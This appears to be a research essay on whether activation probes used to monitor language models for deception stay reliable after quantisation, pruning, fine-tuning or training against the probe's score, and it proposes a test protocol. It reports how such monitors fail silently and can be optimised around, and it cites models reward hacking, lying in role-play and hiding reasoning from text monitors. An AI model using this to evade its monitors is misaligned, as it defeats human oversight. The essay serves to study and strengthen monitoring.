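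Poulis and colleagues found that telling a model to judge whether a statement is correct significantly changes the geometry of truth directions and how well probes generalise. They also found that directions for factual statements emerge in earlier layers than those for reasoning tasks, so a layer chosen with simple facts may be too early for a probe meant to check an argument. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to other conversational formats. Bürger and colleagues' role-play test is one of the easier cases, because they cut each reply off after its first sentence and read the activations there.

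### Statements that are neither true nor false

All four methods sort statements into true and false, but some statements fit neither label. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" uses invented names, and "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" describes a place from a cartoon. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, studied how the labels given to such statements in training affect a probe.

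They changed only the labels and kept the models and statements fixed. They first trained a baseline probe to separate true statements from everything else, including false statements, invented names, fiction and random vectors. They then relabeled one of the last three groups as true, refitted the probe and counted how many of its classifications changed. The probe was sAwMIL, a linear method that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed to allow for statements that are neither true nor false. These are the shares of classifications that changed across sixteen models, recalculated from the published counts.

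| Group relabelled as true | City locations | Medical uses | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 5% | 12% | 41% |
| Fiction | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Random vectors | 3% | 4% | 7% |

The table's totals match the number of true statements in the test sets, so it appears to cover only true statements. In most of the changes for word definitions, the probe stopped labelling a true statement as true. The truth direction for word definitions sometimes turned by nearly 90 degrees.

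Distances between the activations help explain the difference. For cities, statements with invented names were 0.58 from the true statements on the measure that Dies and colleagues used, almost as close as the false statements, at 0.40. Fiction was much further away, at 2.28. Adding fiction to the "true" class can therefore leave the rest of the probe's boundary almost unchanged, but adding invented names requires redrawing the boundary.

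Dies and colleagues interpret the large shifts as a weakness in how models represent truth. The experiment doesn't establish this, because labelling nonsense as true gives the probe a different task, which can require a different direction even if the model represents truth well. The narrower lesson for someone fitting a probe is that decisions about borderline training examples can change the direction a great deal in domains such as word definitions. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with CCS, logistic regression or TTPD, although Dies and colleagues report results for a difference-of-means probe in a supplement.

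### Does the order match the order under pruning?

The percentages in this table are accuracies. All come from Bürger and colleagues except the mass-mean figure, which Fu and colleagues report for the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B.

| Change in the statements | CCS | Mass-mean | Logistic regression | TTPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New topic, both polarities in training | 82% | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| Negation, affirmative training only | Does not apply to statement–negation pairs | Unreliable | Unreliable | Does not apply |
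| "And" and "or" | 70% | Not in the July 2024 comparison | 70% | 75% |
| Lies in role-play | 73% | Not in the July 2024 comparison | 79% | 95% |
| Unfamiliar wording, refitted | Untested | Untested | AUC falls | Untested |
| Added context | Irrelevant text moves scores | Irrelevant text moves scores | Irrelevant text moves scores | Untested |
| New labels for "neither" statements | Untested | Supplementary results only | Untested | Untested |

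By accuracy, the methods rank in broadly the same order as Fu and colleagues found after pruning, with TTPD first or level with logistic regression and CCS last. They compare differently on above-chance retention. The first two rows below compare each method's accuracy on the harder statements with its accuracy on held-out topics, and the last row repeats the pruning result for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Change | CCS | Logistic regression | TTPD |
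|---|---|---|---|
| "And" and "or" | 61% | 45% | 57% |
| Lies in role-play | 71% | 65% | 103% |
| Half of the weights removed | 16% | 69% | 82% |

CCS had the lowest accuracy on the new statements, mainly because it already had the lowest accuracy on the original ones. It kept at least as large a share of its above-chance accuracy as logistic regression did, but its results varied too much between runs for the small differences in its favour to mean much. After pruning, CCS lost nearly all of its above-chance accuracy, while logistic regression kept two-thirds.

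Bürger and colleagues applied an existing CCS direction to new statements, whereas Fu and colleagues had to fit a new one in a pruned model. Their results fit the earlier prediction that CCS is fragile when refitted but degrades about as gradually as a supervised probe when frozen. This support is indirect, because compound sentences and missing weights may do different kinds of damage. Refitting CCS on the compound sentences and applying an existing CCS probe to the pruned model would separate the effect of refitting from the effect of the perturbation.

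## Should robustness be a standard test when choosing a probe for oversight?

Robustness should be a standard test for a probe on a model that will change, but it shouldn't be the first test. Robustness doesn't help if the probe responds to the wrong feature. A fragile probe is also acceptable if the developer can refit it within a day or two of every update and the method still works when refitted.

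### A stale probe gives no warning

Developers often update a model while a monitor is running on it, and they have growing reasons to monitor activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to read. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes the company built to detect in real time when a model cheats on its task to earn a reward. The UK's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general, and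 its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many techniques as poorly understood.

A probe that no longer suits its model still returns a score for every input. Suppose a monitor's scores have a standard deviation of 1, with honest responses centred on 0 and deceptive ones on 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the honest responses and 75% of the deceptive ones. An update then moves the centre of the deceptive responses to 1.5 but doesn't affect the honest ones, so recall drops to 20%. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, alarms fall from about 10,740 to about 10,190 per million responses. Nearly all of the alarms were already false, so losing almost three-quarters of the real detections reduces the total by only about 5%.

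Accuracy on the original model also isn't enough to choose a probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, pruning widened TTPD's lead over the other supervised probes from 3 points to between 8 and 11, which nobody could have predicted from the original scores. The gaps were smaller on the other two models, so this result supports testing robustness, but not always choosing TTPD.

### Can regular refitting replace the test?

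If a probe is easy to refit, a schedule for rechecking it may matter more than the method used to fit it. Refitting certainly takes little compute. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments that updated a harmfulness probe after every step of fine-tuning, reusing the same 1,500 labelled completions. Running 1,500 short texts through a model takes far less compute than training it. Duan's refitted monitors recovered nearly all of their lost AUC, and the label-free realignment worked in every case that needed it.

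Some probes don't need refitting. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models on comparisons between truthful and deceptive responses, and used a logistic regression probe on the middle layer to flag suspicious responses. Flagged responses went to a careful, expensive simulated labeller, and the rest went to a cheap simulated one that usually preferred a plausible lie to the truth. With a threshold that caught 99% of deceptive responses, the share of final responses that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion.

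Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the probe frozen while they trained the model. When they retrained the probe on the final model's activations, the rates of undetected deception stayed within the normal variation between runs. Using 4-bit instead of 16-bit weights made no difference to undetected deception, the detector's AUC or its false alarms. The update was gentle, because they kept each model's outputs close to those of its starting point. Even so, the results are evidence from something like real use that compression and moderate training can leave a lie detector's performance unchanged.

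Changing the data did far more harm. Detectors trained and used on the same kind of conversation flagged fewer than 3% of truthful responses while catching 90% of deceptive ones, on all models above 1 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on MASK, a benchmark of prompts that pressure a model to lie, and on the Qwen models these flagged more than 30% of truthful responses while catching the same share of deceptive ones. At the strictest settings, a detector trained on text from other sources flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful responses.

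That last result also limits the case for scheduled refitting. True/false labels for statements about cities stay valid from one model to the next, but a collection of deceptive responses can go out of date because the new model's responses may be written differently. Refitting then requires collecting and labeling new examples, which is the expensive part of the process.

The choice of method still matters when probes are rechecked on a schedule, because the method has to work when refitted. After pruning, a refitted CCS probe scored barely above chance, even though the model still held a usable truth signal. A developer who refitted CCS on schedule could therefore replace a working monitor with a broken one. I don't think robustness tests and rechecking schedules compete, because the refitted half of the test shows whether a schedule can work at all.

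### A stable probe can track the wrong thing

Retention compares a probe's score before and after a change to the model, but it doesn't measure what the probe responds to. A probe that tracked how familiar a statement sounds might score 65% on both the original and the quantised model, for a perfect retention of 1. Choosing probes by retention could even favour such features, because errors disturb a probe's reading less when activations vary more strongly along its direction.

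In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that responds to the wrong thing. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. A standard deception probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Pruning the model or adding noise would not reveal this fault, because the probe already has it on the original model.

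Probes of this kind learn from pairs of system prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive, so they target the intention to deceive rather than truth. The standard probe's AUC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten deception datasets. At 0.374, it usually ranks honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts in the training data. They didn't vary the model's weights in that analysis, but Duan's typical losses of AUC, under 0.01 for quantisation and about 0.04 to 0.06 for fine-tuning, are small compared with the spread of 0.61 between datasets.

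Matching the probe to the type of deception helped. The best single replacement raised the mean AUC from 0.689 to 0.721, and picking the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The second gain is an upper bound because Natarajan and colleagues chose each dataset's best probe using the same data they scored it on. When they chose the best probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other, it ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them, match probes to it, and keep validating the probes as conditions change.

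Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad question three common assumptions about truth probes: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one direction, that human labels match what the model has learned, and that the signal is at the last token. Each assumption can be checked with very little effort.

- Give the probe statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A confident verdict can't come from anything the model has learned about Staakess.
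- Separate the facts the model knows from those it doesn't. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false on any map, but a model that never learned where Bissau is has no basis for representing it as false.
- Cut the sentence short. "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value yet, so a confident score there is a warning.

Testing robustness is still useful even if validity comes first, as these objections imply. A probe can pass all three checks on the original model and fail them on an updated one, so it makes sense to rerun the checks after each perturbation.

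### Letting the probe abstain

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also partly address silent failure. Their probe uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single verdict. The experimenter chooses a cutoff that keeps the right label in the set for, say, 90% of labelled calibration statements. On new statements from the same distribution, the set will then contain the right label at least 90% of the time on average. The probe gives a verdict when the set has one label and in effect abstains when it has more than one.

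If a change to the model halves the gap between the two round clouds from the first section, calibrating each class for 90% coverage gives the following results.

| Situation | Right label is in the set | Probe abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 14% |
| Altered model, old calibration | 78% | 20% |
| Altered model, new calibration | 90% | 51% |

With the old calibration, coverage falls from the guaranteed 90% to 78%. Recalibrating restores 90% coverage and lets an overseer see the damage, because the probe now abstains on half of the statements. However, recalibrating requires labelled statements run through the altered model. The guarantee is also an average, so coverage could be much worse on one topic than another.

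### What if there are no labels?

A strict robustness requirement would probably rule out CCS, which is designed for tasks where nobody can supply trusted labels. Choosing a supervised probe instead doesn't help if there are no trusted labels to train it on.

Supervised probes are available more often than this suggests, because developers can train them on labelled examples from easier material. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on 612 simple factual statements from Marks and Tegmark and applied it to conversations in which a model had something to hide. The detector transferred reasonably well on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, though it raised more false alarms than one trained on such conversations.

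CCS also has label-free competitors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons in open models to detect harmful text, with no training or labels. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it helped uncover cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Its output is an explanation for an auditor to read, which is hard to compare directly with a CCS score. The explanations could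 also become less accurate if the audited model changes, since both language models learned from one particular model's activations.

A fair test would compare CCS with other methods that need no labels for the task in question. A CCS probe with poor retention may still be the best of these.

The robustness test has a labelling problem of its own, because nobody can compute recall or retention without knowing which statements are false. There is a weaker check that needs no labels. Run the same statements through the old and new models, apply the frozen probe to both, and count how many verdicts flip. If a share $d$ of them flip, then

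$$|\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}| \le d,$$

because a verdict that stays the same is as right or wrong as it was before. If 3% of verdicts flip, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 3 points. This works for any frozen probe, including CCS. It says little about rare events, though. When one response in 1,000 is deceptive, flipping 0.1% of verdicts could wipe out every detection.

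### Training that uses the probe's score

A test based on random perturbations gives little information about how well a probe will work after training that rewards a low probe score. Such training is directed at the probe, unlike compression or ordinary fine-tuning. In 4,096 dimensions, a random change typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so a probe can tolerate large random changes and still be vulnerable to a small change directed at it.

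*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this kind of training with a probe's score as the only signal for improving behaviour. With a frozen probe, the training loss fell to zero but the models still complied with many harmful requests, so the probe no longer tracked the behaviour. Updating the probe after each step substantially reduced harmful compliance. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score on MASK rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single updated linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. Retraining the probe from scratch at each step worked about as well as updating it.

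New linear probes fitted after training could still detect the signal. Their AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 on the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. New probes did about as well on the models trained against a frozen harmfulness probe. These scores are for the best layer after at most 50 training steps, and the paper doesn't establish what stronger optimisation would do.

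This objection limits what a robustness test can show, but the test is still valid for ordinary updates, meaning those that made no use of the probe's score. If a developer trains the model on the score, the old probe's readings no longer count as independent evidence, and the developer needs to fit a new probe and test behaviour separately. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their detector only to decide who labelled each response, never as a direct reward, which may be part of why it kept working.

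### A workable test

Each candidate probe must first pass the validity checks on the original model. Those that pass are then all tested under the same set of changes to the model.

| Change | Versions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None, but a different batch size | One | Shows how much scores vary when nothing is wrong |
| 4-bit weights | GPTQ and AWQ | Common in deployment |
| 2-bit weights | AQLM | Stress test |
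| Half of the weights removed | Wanda, unstructured and 2:4 | Separates the methods most clearly so far |
| Gaussian noise in the weights | Several draws, matched in size to the 4-bit and pruning errors | Separates the amount of error from its pattern |
| Fine-tuning | Three adapters each for general instructions, safety and the deployment's own subject | The main threat to frozen probes |

For every altered model, the experimenter scores the frozen probe at its old threshold, the frozen probe at a new threshold, and a refitted probe. Comparing the first two shows whether simply resetting the threshold would be enough. For CCS, the experimenter should fix which end of the probe's output scale means "true" before looking at the test set, and report the results from every random start.

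Seeds matter for both probe fitting and fine-tuning. Each method needs at least five training samples, but refitting a probe many times on one fine-tuned model doesn't show how the next fine-tuned model will behave. The table therefore specifies several adapters, and the intervals should come from resampling adapters as well as statements.

The main measure is recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Estimating it takes plenty of honest examples. If 10 out of 1,000 exceed the threshold, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, whereas 100 out of 10,000 narrows the range to between 0.8% and 1.2%. A probe with no skill flags the same share of honest and deceptive responses, so retention should subtract the false-positive rate (FPR):

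$$R = \frac{\text{recall after} - \text{FPR after}}{\text{recall before} - \text{FPR before}}.$$

Suppose recall falls from 75% to 60% while the false positive rate stays at 1%, so that $R$ is 0.80. With separate samples of 500 deceptive responses before and after the perturbation, the 95% interval for $R$ is about ±0.07. Using the same 500 responses both times can narrow it to about ±0.04, if the probe catches none afterwards that it missed before. Neither interval includes the error in the threshold.

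Finally, the test needs a baseline that reads only text, such as a separate language model that judges the same responses at the same false-positive rate. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that common truth probes sometimes did worse than simply asking the model. A probe with respectable retention can still fall below the baseline. If the text-only monitor catches 65% of deceptive responses, the probe in the last example, with a retention of 0.80, has gone from 10 points better than the monitor to 5 points worse.

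That baseline can be strong. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they would not count any harmful conversations that both systems missed. Self-assessment has no fixed direction that could become outdated, because the assessor changes with the model. But it relies on what the model writes about itself, and probes are meant to avoid that reliance.

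### One model that stays put, another that keeps changing

The same results can lead to different choices. The recall figures below are invented.

| Probe | Original model | Frozen, after an update | Refitted, after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 78% |
| B | 70% | 63% | 68% |

If a developer quantises a model once and never changes it again, only the refitted column matters, and A scores 10 points higher there. The developer could skip most of the perturbations and test both probes on the final model.

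Suppose the model keeps changing, and let $f$ be the share of the time that the probe has not yet been refitted to the current version. Average recall, in percent, is then $78 - 38f$ for A and $68 - 5f$ for B. These are equal when $f$ is about 0.30. With monthly updates, A is the better choice if refitting takes less than nine days. With weekly updates and a three-day delay, B is better, with an average recall of 66% compared with 62% for A.

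The answer changes again if the developer has a fallback. Suppose a text-only monitor catches 60% of deceptive responses, and the developer switches to it whenever A is out of date. A's average becomes $78 - 18f$, and B does better only if A is out of date more than 77% of the time. With weekly updates and a three-day delay, A averages 70% and B 66%. In this example, the developer gains more from knowing when to stop relying on a probe than from choosing the more robust one.

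For CCS, a refitted probe may perform worse than the old one, in which case it is sensible to keep the old probe and realign it.

The frozen column matters most when a developer releases a model's weights together with a monitor. Other people will fine-tune the model, and many will never refit the probe. In that case $f$ is close to 1, and B catches 63% of deceptive responses, compared with 40% for A.
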